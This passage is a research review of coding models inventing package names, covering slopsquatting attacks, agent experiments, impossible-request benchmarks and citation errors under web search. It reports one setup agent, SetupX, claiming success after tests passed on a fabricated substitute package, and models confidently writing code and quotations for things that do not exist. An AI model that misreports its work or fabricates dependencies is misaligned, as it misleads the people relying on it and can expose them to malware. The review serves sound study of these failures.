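Making models larger does not seem to remove the errors that are hardest to detect. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. In *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), the best detectors of three kinds scored 79% to 84% on Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, but only 65% to 68% on GPT-4o's, on a scale where 50% is chance.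 Neither comparison includes a leading model from late 2026.

The closed-book design also does not cover an agent that misreports a tool's output or falsely claims to have run a test, because the relevant fact in those cases is in the transcript, not the weights. It also leaves out the agent's ability to look things up. An agent that searches for the date of every lighthouse it mentions might correct Model C's error, but one that searches only when its own answer looks doubtful would leave 1869 in place.

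## Software packages that do not exist, from 2024 to 2026

Invented software packages are unusually easy to count because a program can check in a second whether a package exists. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, counted them in answers from 16 models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, later put the same programming questions to five newer models. The lowest rate among the models tested hardly changed, with 3.59% of the packages named being invented in the first study and 3.63% in the second.

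### Registries, install commands and slopsquatting

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for jobs such as reading spreadsheets or drawing charts. The popular programming languages Python and JavaScript each have a central public catalogue of packages, called a registry (PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript). A developer or an agent fetches a package with a command such as `pip install pandas`. The installer looks up that exact name, downloads whatever is published under it and may run some of the code immediately.

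Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model programming questions, collect the names of nonexistent packages it recommends, and publish malicious code under one of them. A developer who later gets the same recommendation and follows it downloads the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting, a play on typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular packages. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, credits the word to Seth Larson.

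In early 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado tested whether anyone would download such a package. Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and published a harmless package under one of the names they repeatedly invented. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. The name closely resembled the correct install command for a real tool, so some downloads may have come from people who made the same mistake without a model.

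### How often the models of 2024 invented packages

Half the prompts in the first study were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. A language model wrote the other half from the official descriptions of popular packages, so at least one suitable package existed for each of those tasks. The researchers ran 19,200 Python prompts on all 16 models and 19,200 JavaScript prompts on 14 of them, producing 576,000 code samples.

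Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers got most of the package names by asking the models. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. They also repeated the original prompt and asked which packages the task would require. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's full list of January 2024.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average share of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, and 21.7% for the open ones. These are shares of package mentions, not of programs that fail to run. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) found that the models they tested invented packages much more often when the prompt explicitly asked for a recommendation.

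Few of the invented Python package names closely resembled real ones. About 13% differed from a real name by one or two characters, and almost half differed by six or more. Only 0.17% were names of packages that had once existed. Confusion between languages explained more of them, since 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages.

### Why the same invented names come back

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A name that a model gives with 90% probability would appear in all ten only about a third of the time, so many of the names in the first group must have been close to certain. Selecting prompts that had already produced an invented name favours names that a model gives often.

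This explains why changing how the software picks tokens helped so little. Three settings that discard unlikely tokens raised the rate of invented packages by an average of 1.16%. Lower temperatures reduced the rate, but for the OpenAI models the difference between temperatures of 0 and 1 was small.

A model can use an invented package name in code with near certainty and still reject it when asked about it directly. The researchers took real and invented names from the models' own output and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four models tested were right more than 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo recognized 89% of the package names it had invented. The fourth model, CodeLlama, called most names valid. For the first three, many invented packages seem close to semantic illusions, although a yes-or-no question about a name does not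 quite reword the original task.

### What instructions, retrieval and training left behind

Li and Gao tried two one-line instructions on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using 20,721 coding questions. They then tried a longer procedure in which they listed the packages in the model's draft, asked it separately whether each one existed, and had it rewrite the code using only those it had confirmed.

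| Instruction | Packages named | Invented | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,925 | 146 | 7.6% |
| Do not recommend unreachable packages | 1,398 | 90 | 6.4% |
| Avoid recommending packages | 809 | 46 | 5.7% |
| Confirm each package, then rewrite | 1,569 | 57 | 3.6% |

(Li and Gao give 7.48% for the first row, but their counts come to 7.6%.)

The first one-line instruction reduced the number of invented packages the model named by 38% and the number of real ones by 26%. The second reduced them by 68% and 57%. Because the model named fewer packages of both kinds, the figures in the last column barely improved. An answer that leaves out a package may be of little use to a developer who needs it for the task.

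The confirmation procedure, which never consulted a registry, removed 61% of the invented packages and only 15% of the real ones. The same model that had invented a name often rejected it when asked only about that name, probably because working code needs some name in that position, whereas "no" is an ordinary answer to a yes-or-no question. The 57 invented packages that remained either passed the model's own check or were added during the rewrite.

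Spracklen and colleagues tested stronger remedies on two small open models. For retrieval, they wrote 65,000 short statements about what the 20,000 most popular Python packages are for, and gave the model the five closest matches with each prompt. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether its packages were valid and, if it rejected any, had it try again without them, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on 560,000 of the study's responses after filtering out every invented package.

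| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Retrieval added five suggested packages to the prompt, but the model didn't have to use them, and they might not include a suitable one when a task needed a less popular package. Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, which labeled most package names valid.

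Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the combined version, but it also made the models worse at writing code. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the share that DeepSeek solved on the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The training examples taught the models to list packages, not to write programs, so the decline may come from that narrow training rather than from learning to avoid invented names.

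Retrieval is also less dependable than it appears from these two models. In 2026 Djire and colleagues tested it on eight small open models in four programming languages, and it lowered the rate of invented packages in 18 of the 32 combinations. They also scored whether the recommended packages suited the task, which guards against the problem in Li and Gao's counts. On average, always taking the most probable token gave the best balance between avoiding invented names and recommending useful packages.

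### The same questions in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov, an independent researcher, collected 199,840 answers from five models, one per prompt from each model. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces every figure in the earlier versions, which gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%.

Part of the correction concerns Python packages whose install and import names differ. Developers install the image package Pillow under that name but load it with `import PIL`. A checker that treats every import name as a package name can therefore mark correct code as invented. Earlier versions made this mistake and relied on package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all the checks agreed. A package published after the model's answer still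 counted as invented.

| Model | Invented, of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
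| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on the first measure and first on the second. For almost a third of the prompts, it declined to answer or returned no usable code, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. About 3.1% of its remaining answers contained an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the group.

Although the prompts match, the comparison with 2024 is rough. Churilov took package names from the code itself, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages. If such questions produce more invented names, as Li and Gao found, the 2024 models would have had lower rates under Churilov's method, and the newer models appear at best equal to them. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. On the other hand, Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini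 at its minimal reasoning setting and both Claude models without extended thinking, and more reasoning might have lowered their rates.

The clearest change is that the rate for an open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now falls within the range of the commercial ones. It is a single model, though, and Churilov expects that smaller open models may still have rates like those of 2024. JavaScript had a higher rate than Python in 2024, but Python has the higher rate for all five newer models. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming gives a model more ways to assemble a plausible name, but did not test this.

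In both studies, the rates were higher for recent topics. In Churilov's data, they were also about twice as high for the machine-written tasks as for the Stack Overflow questions. The rate of invented packages may therefore be lower than the headline figures for ordinary questions about well-known tools, and higher for unusual or very new requirements.

### Names that all five models invent

Together, the five models invented 2,282 different package names, 104 of which came from all five. These shared names make up under 5% of the list but 42% of all mentions of invented names. A malicious package published under one of them could reach users of four companies' models.

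In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. The figures are not directly comparable, because a name is less likely to be shared by every model in a large group than by every model in a small one. However, the overlap between pairs of models was also low at that time. Li and Gao found overlaps of 6% and 11% between the packages invented by models of the same family. The average overlap between pairs of Churilov's models was 22%, even though most pairs consisted of models from different companies.

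Churilov proposes two causes. The first is shared training text: tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its import name or an informal name, and models from companies that train on the same public pages learn the same mistake. The second is a naming convention that models extend too far. The main package of Ember, a JavaScript framework, includes parts with names such as `@ember/service`, which a program can load but a developer cannot install separately. A model that has seen many installable packages with names of that form may write an install command for `@ember/service` too.

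Neither explanation has direct evidence from training data. More than half of the shared names are one character away from the name of a registered package, which fits the idea that slightly wrong names are in common circulation. But the registries now hold so many packages that close matches are common, and 81 of the 104 names are within two characters of a registered one. The prompts may also contribute, since all five of Churilov's models received the same ones, and Li and Gao found that 5% to 11% of invented names simply repeated a word from the prompt.

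Either cause would produce recurring errors, because the model has learned a wrong name or a rule that generates one. An instruction to use only real packages does not specify which package names are real.

### How many invented names somebody registers

Within roughly six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had become real packages. One contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. Some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserve such names so that attackers cannot use them.

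A mistaken upload made Churilov's list of shared names public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. Published and unpublished names became packages at about the same rate, so the leak had no visible effect. However, the groups were small, and the comparison could reliably have detected only a rise from about 1% to more than 10%.

Six months after the models wrote their answers, a registry lookup would still have rejected 99% of the invented names. It would have accepted the few that somebody had since registered, which are the only ones that can do harm. Spracklen and colleagues make the same objection to filtering a model's output against a list of existing packages, since an attacker can get onto the list by publishing a package. A list of packages with an established record would be safer but would need constant upkeep.

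In Churilov's data, models also recommended at least 23 package names that had hosted malware, which the registries had already taken down.

An invented package name can spread without any model repeating it. In the incident Eriksen traced, about a hundred of the affected repositories were direct copies of the original project, one user had pasted the instruction files into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated them into Japanese. When an agent runs a command of this type, the installer asks for permission to download the missing package, and according to Eriksen, agents and most people simply agree.

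### Coding agents with search and live checks

Churilov tested models that answered from memory. None could search the web, query a registry, or try an install command and read the error message. Agents that can should invent fewer packages, but there is little evidence on how many they still invent.

Park compared plain models with agents on web-development tasks that each combined at least four advanced areas and asked for the latest libraries. The plain models usually named only real packages, with occasional spikes of two to four invented ones on prompts that called for several new libraries at once. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex invented packages at roughly half that rate, with spikes of only one or two. A third agent, Cursor, did better still with added tools for web search and current documentation, though it sometimes took a package name from a JavaScript page and used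 it for Python.

The halving is weak evidence. Park ran the agents by hand on only the ten of 100 tasks where the plain models had done worst. Results on tasks chosen that way would probably improve on a second attempt even without any tools. The supposedly invented name in Park's worked example is actually the import name of a real monitoring toolkit, the kind of false alarm that Churilov later removed. Trend Micro also sells security products.

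*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, provides similar evidence. As the baseline for a different experiment, the researchers ran three coding agents with an ordinary instruction file. OpenCode and OpenHands executed an install command for a nonexistent package in 1.1% of cases, and Claude Code did so in 3.3%. The agents appear to have used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024. Outside an agent, that model invented a package in 3.5% of its responses, but the tasks differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

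Most code changes by agents add no new package, so they give the agent no chance to invent one. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that agents had submitted to real projects, and only 1.3% added a new package. If 3% of those included an invented package, there would be about ten cases in the collection. Pull requests also leave out any failed installs that an agent corrected before submitting.

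The best evidence on current models concerns a related error, outdated version numbers. These versions are real, so they are not fabrications, but the error often arises in the same way, when a model writes a remembered detail without looking it up. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 programming tasks, three times each, to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Among runs that used the expected package, Opus wrote an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%.

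How often the agents wrote outdated versions depended heavily on the tools. Neither agent wrote one for PyPI or npm, where they mostly used install commands that fetch the latest release automatically. GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software, has no such command, and both agents wrote an outdated version for it in all 30 runs. For Java packages, Opus queried the registry before writing in 24 of 30 runs and ended up with 6 outdated versions, while DeepSeek queried it in 14 and ended up with 19. Both agents could look up the latest version, but they did so reliably only where the usual way of doing the job included a lookup.

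Models that rely on memory make more errors when the fact is new. A GitHub project's address includes its owner's name, and *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models invented the owner for 92% of recent trending projects.

 

Sharma and colleagues' program, YUL, checks packages automatically instead of leaving the model to decide whether to check. It intercepts each change to a project's list of packages, compares every entry with the registry and blocks the change if a package is outdated or does not exist. The agent then gets an error message and tries again. With YUL, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first written an outdated one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. The researchers report no rate for packages that agents invent unprompted, although YUL did block a nonexistent package that they had told Claude Code to add.

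DeepSeek did not always trust correct information from the registry. In 11 runs, its written reasoning treated YUL's message as a possible attack because the suggested releases were newer than anything in its training data. In one run, it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist" when it did. Opus never objected in this way, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to Claude Code's built-in instructions to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user. OpenCode passed on the same text as an unexplained tool error.

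Agents do not always correct the error after an install fails, either. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to set up software that needed a package they had no credentials to download. The only ways to make the software's tests pass were to write a substitute for the package or to alter the tests. One system, SetupX, reported success after the tests passed with a fabricated substitute.

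## What coding models do when asked to use something that does not exist

Sometimes a user asks for code that uses a nonexistent package, perhaps after misremembering its name or copying it from instructions that another model wrote. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on such requests and on requests for mathematically impossible programs. The models wrote code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%.

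Coding models are much more likely to use a nonexistent package when the request names it. When Churilov gave DeepSeek V3.2 ordinary JavaScript questions, 2.9% of the packages it named did not exist. Dasu and colleagues gave the same model 22 requests to use a particular nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package, and it complied with all 22. The first figure is a share of package names and the second a share of responses, but that difference cannot explain a gap this wide.

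### Impossible requests and solvable controls

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that they describe as unsatisfiable, each with a note explaining the problem. In one group, the obstacle is usually a known mathematical limit. One request is for a program that counts exactly how many different items appear in a data stream while using a small, fixed amount of memory. Another group names things that sound real but do not exist, such as packages, compiler options and language features. The smallest group fits the description less strictly, since it includes misspelled names of real packages, where the right response is to correct the spelling.

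Impossible requests make it easy to tell inventions from bugs, because any program offered as a solution must rely on something false. When a program for an ordinary task fails its tests, either could be the cause. Dasu and colleagues separate the two by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A sorting program with a wrong boundary has a bug, because the debugger only needs to move the boundary. A program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` contains an invention, because no such module exists and the debugger would have to remove the import.

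A model that refused everything would score perfectly on such requests, so the test also includes 91 controls, which change a request just enough to make it possible. One impossible request is for software that guarantees agreement among computers with no limit on message delays, even if one crashes. A control on the same subject allows timeouts, and working systems of that type exist.

Only one of the 1,547 control responses was a wrongful refusal, so the refusals of impossible requests do not come from general caution. In another 5% of the control responses, the model made something up although a real solution existed. The models that did this most also tended to hallucinate most on the impossible requests, which suggests that the 270 requests measure a general tendency to make things up, not just susceptibility to trick questions.

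Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the responses with access to the researchers' notes, and agreed with one author's labels on 94% of a sample of 138. It had no label for ordinary bugs, so a response to a control could be labelled "correct" because it used real things, even if the code did not work. The low rate of wrongful refusals may also be higher for genuine packages that are new or rarely used, since a more sceptical model would be most likely to reject those.

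### A manual for an invented package

In one request, a developer on a deadline wants to use the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist, to load environment variables from a file. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords.

DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion weights, began with the command `npm install dotenv-vault-lite`. It then showed how to load the package at the start of a program and set three options (which file to read, its text encoding, and whether to print debugging information). A real package called dotenv has the same three options, so the model had apparently applied that package's documentation to the invented name. It added a TypeScript version and sound advice against committing the settings file to version control. But if an attacker had registered the name, a developer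 who followed these instructions would give the attacker's code access to the passwords in that file. Sixteen of the 17 models failed this request.

Other answers contained invented evidence. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, credited Microsoft with a fictional package for cleaning user-submitted HTML. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B supported a false claim about computer memory with a made-up quotation from an Intel manual.

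The models did far better when the name looked wrong. They hallucinated in 14% of responses to requests that misspelled a real package, but in 94% of responses to requests that named a fictional npm package. A misspelling resembles a name the model has seen many times, whereas an invented name such as `express-fastrouter` looks plausible. Misspellings can still cause errors. *Library Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study cited by Dasu and colleagues, showed that misspellings and requests with future dates can lead models to import invented libraries.

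The models fell for fictional Python packages in 63% of responses, less often than for fictional npm packages. In Churilov's data, where the models chose the packages themselves, Python had the higher error rate. One possible reason is that npm has so many packages that almost any plausible name might exist. A model's own guesses would then be right more often, and a made-up name in a request would be harder to recognize as fake.

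### What larger models learn to refuse

The table gives hallucination rates by model size, measured in billions of weights.

| Size | Models | All 270 requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible inventions | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 or more | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Without access to a package registry, a model can accurately report only that it does not recognize a name such as `serde_ultra`. Public text rarely mentions that a package does not exist, and a package missing from the training data may have been published since. By contrast, a model can learn from textbooks that certain problems have no solution, and a single theorem can apply to any number of requests.

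These groups differ in more than size. The largest models are also newer than the smallest, and the 12 models with up to 32 billion weights ran in a compressed form that may have made them less accurate. Two models from the same family, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, are a closer comparison. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

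MiniMax-M3 was the exception among the large models, with a rate of 31% on plausible inventions and 50% on npm and Rust packages. It also reasons at such length that it used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without answering on 28 of the 361 requests and controls, eight of which were solvable. With a limit eight times as high, it still failed to answer five.

Reasoning does not always help either. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size that does not reason before answering.

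### Models that express doubt and write the code anyway

In 66% of the hallucinations, the model presented its code as correct without any caveat, which Dasu and colleagues call confident fabrication. In 19%, it warned that the requested thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway (hedged compliance). In another 13%, it quietly solved a different problem or dropped a condition.

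Hedged compliance is therefore not a confident error, but a warning about the package is less useful when an agent does the work, because the code goes into a file or a terminal and runs regardless of the surrounding text.

In these responses, the model writes down the problem but does not go on to refuse, so simple ignorance does not explain them. A likely reason is that the user asked for code, which makes code a probable continuation even after a sentence that undermines it.

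Models that hallucinated less were more likely to include a warning when they did. Warnings accompanied 4% of hallucinations from the two models with the highest hallucination rates and 29% from the three with the lowest. As a share of all impossible requests, hallucinations with warnings made up about 3.5% for the first group and nearly 8% for the second. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later learn to act on it, but the evidence is thin. The trend across all 17 models narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and the judge matched the human label for the type of hallucination only 67% of the time. The paper also does not report how often models attach needless warnings to solvable requests, so the warnings may reflect a general habit of hedging rather than doubt about a particular request.

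Dasu and colleagues propose withholding code when the model's response includes a warning that it may not work. Even if this caught every such response, the hallucination rate would fall only from 54% to about 44%, because most hallucinations include no warning. They also propose asking the model whether a request is feasible before asking it for the code. This could prevent more hallucinations, since a model may reject a name when asked about it directly, as GPT-4o-mini often did in Li and Gao's experiment. Dasu and colleagues did not test either proposal, or an instruction such as "check that the package exists".

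### Routine tasks and open questions

They did, however, vary the setting. Each request appears in one of ten, such as a task for internal documentation or a question from someone learning a programming language.

| Setting | Requests | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% |
| Modernizing a service | 26 | 63% |
| Request from a tech lead | 29 | 56% |
| Deadline | 24 | 52% |
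| Casual question | 30 | 44% |
| Question from a learner | 32 | 43% |

The rate in the documentation setting was 21 percentage points higher than in the two question settings (95% confidence interval: 8 to 34 points). Pressure from a deadline or a tech lead produced rates in between. Dasu and colleagues think the rate depends on whether the request sounds like work that somebody has already approved. If they are right, a coding agent that receives its tasks from an issue tracker is at greater risk than a chatbot that answers a person's questions.

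The size of the gap is uncertain because no request appears in more than one setting, so some settings may have had harder requests. This could matter a good deal, since the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model only 15%. The order of the settings stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the type of request. But comparing the highest of ten rates with the two lowest, after seeing the results, tends to exaggerate a difference. Testing every request in all ten settings would give a firmer answer. Le Jeune and colleagues used a similar design when they tested the same false claims in different tones.

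### Hallucinated code that runs

About 47% of the hallucinations would fail when the computer tried to install, import or call something that does not exist, provided that nobody had registered the name. Another 43% use only real packages and functions. The code can run, and the false part is a comment, a function name or the explanation around it. For example, a program might estimate the number of different items in a stream while a comment describes the count as exact. (The rest contained broken syntax or no code.)

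About three-quarters of the hallucinations that can run came from requests for theoretically impossible things. But 18% of the hallucinations about plausible inventions could also run, because the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. A registry lookup would not flag that code. It would also accept `pywfm`, which MiniMax-M2.7 recommended for reading oscilloscope files, because a Python package with that name exists, though it does something unrelated.

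In 21% of all hallucinations, the code runs and the model gives no caveat, so neither an error message nor the model's wording would alert a developer to the problem.

### Closed models of 2026

All 17 models have publicly available weights, and Dasu and colleagues caution that closed models may behave differently. The closest evidence on closed models comes from tests of false premises. Arena, which compares language models, published results for BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Three models judged whether each answer clearly rejected the question.

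Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 91% of the time, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. DeepSeek V3.2, which was also in Dasu's study, did so 13% of the time. The open model Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, so the divide is not simply between closed and open models. Extended reasoning made the results worse for most model families outside Anthropic. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer.

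Anthropic tested whether several Claude models would reject false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of the premises, Opus 4.6 rejected 76% and Haiku 4.5 rejected 57%.

These figures suggest that the best closed models of early 2026 would refuse more of Dasu's impossible requests than most of the 17 did. They are weaker evidence about fictional packages, because a careful reader can find the flaw in a nonsensical question or a theoretical impossibility, but a fictional package name may look normal. Software was also only one of five subjects in the Arena test, and the questions did not ask for code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came first, was one of the three judges. None of these models is among the leading ones of late 2026.

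### Supplying the documentation

If a model does not know what exists, software can add the relevant documentation to its prompt, which helps with some errors but causes others. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 622 tasks, each of which required one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The model wrote a draft, the software searched for documentation that matched it, and the model tried again with the result. The researchers set up the search to return the right page only half the time. The table shows how often GPT-4o made a valid function call.

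| Documentation | Common functions | Rare functions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always supplied | 54.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Supplied only when needed | 94.2% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Always supplying a page improved calls to rare functions but worsened calls to common ones by much more. GPT-4o could already call most of the common functions correctly, and a wrong page caused it to make mistakes. In the last row, the software supplied a page only if the function in the draft did not exist or if the model had given some part of the function's name a probability below 80%. This prevented the harm to common calls, but nearly 45% of the calls to rare functions were still invalid.

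The page's contents also matter, because knowing that a function exists is often not enough to use it correctly. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues always gave a small model the right page. The function's name alone raised valid calls from 42% to 53%, while a specification listing its required and optional inputs raised them to 87%.

Accurate documentation can also mislead a model. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open models with up to 70 billion weights write requests to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. On 395 constructed tasks, documentation cut requests for operations the service does not offer by 82%, and the share of correct requests rose from 13% to 22%. On 28 tasks from real projects, documentation cut such requests by only 10%, and correctness barely changed.

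When the prompt already named the right operation, giving the models documentation reduced the number of answers with invented inputs by more than half, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The models had started adding real but unnecessary inputs. For example, one service has an optional setting that makes its replies easier for people to read. The setting appears on every page of the documentation, and the models often included it when the task did not call for it.

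Maninger and colleagues also tried blocking every token that would violate a service's specification. This eliminated invented operations and inputs, but a request made entirely of real parts can still do the wrong thing. When the models had to write the whole request, only 28% of the answers to the constructed tasks were correct.

More recent models also benefit from documentation. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches the web for documentation, generates code and then checks it. In a test on 300 tasks involving fast-changing Python frameworks, GPT-5's hallucinated libraries fell from 28 to 11 with this system. That category includes nonexistent parts of real libraries.

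Most of the benefit seems to come from the documentation. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system reduced library errors of all types from 196 to 114, but only to 177 without the documentation. The system also installs missing packages automatically if PyPI lists them, so it could install one that an attacker had registered under an invented name.

In all three studies, the tasks had real solutions that documentation could describe. A fictional package has no documentation, and a search for `dotenv-vault-lite` may return pages about real packages with similar names. If a model responds to those pages as GPT-4o did to the wrong ones in Jain's experiment, it could treat them as documentation for the requested package. An empty search result would be more informative, but only if the model treats it as a reason to stop.

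## Web search and invented citations

Documentation helped coding models choose functions that exist, but it often didn't help them write correct code. Web search has a similar effect on citations. A model with search is much more likely to cite a real source, but the source may not support the sentence that cites it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the two errors separately. On research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the cited source, down from 83.9% without search.

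### Checking the source and checking the claim

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published by 2023, so that the models would probably have seen them in training. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, for three turns in all. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. This makes the answers checkable, but it may also lead a model to invent a reference when it can't remember one.

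To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and took up to five cited claims from each answer. A program built on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then searches the web for each claim, downloads pages and PDFs, and applies two tests:

- Reference: does the source exist, and do the details in the citation match it?
- Content: does the source fully support the claim?

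A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination, so a true statement with the wrong source attached counts as one. In the instructions for legal claims, a wrong year or page number fails the first test, and partial support fails the second.

One of the claims, citing a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues, was that SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, gathers challenging questions on diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim passes the first test because the paper exists and the citation details are right. For the second test, the program has to check the claim against the paper's text. The paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time, which contradicts the part about time-sensitive knowledge, and one false part is enough to fail the whole claim. If the model had given the year as 2022, the claim would have failed the first test as well.

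Anyone who looked up the title would find a real paper and might trust the sentence. Reading the source takes much longer. Fan and colleagues tested their program against the judgments of two postgraduate students, who spent around ten hours checking a little over 120 claims. The program agreed with the students on 97% of the references but only 88% of the content judgments, while the students agreed with each other on about 93% of both. The program is also given only about 1,500 words of the most relevant text for each claim, so it may miss support elsewhere in a long paper and overcount content failures.

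Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for these the program checks the whole response and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. HalluHard's overall averages therefore combine per-claim rates with per-response rates.

### What search fixed

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without search.

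| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average rate, and most of the drop came from research and medicine. The rates for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming rose with search, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

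For research questions, most claims with a faulty reference also fail the content test, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. Subtracting the claims with faulty references from all hallucinations leaves those that cite a real source correctly but go beyond it or contradict it.

| Research questions | Faulty reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Passed both tests |
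|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| The same with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the faulty references from both models, but the share of GPT-5.2's claims in the middle column barely changed. With search, 88% of GPT-5.2's remaining errors and 76% of Claude's had a sound reference, so looking up the titles would not have exposed them.

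A search result usually lists a title and an address, which is enough for a model to copy a real reference, but to support a claim it needs the source's text. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that has only the title and perhaps a short extract presumably fills in the rest from what it learned in training. That recall is less reliable for details than for titles. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because titles appear on many web pages, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text.

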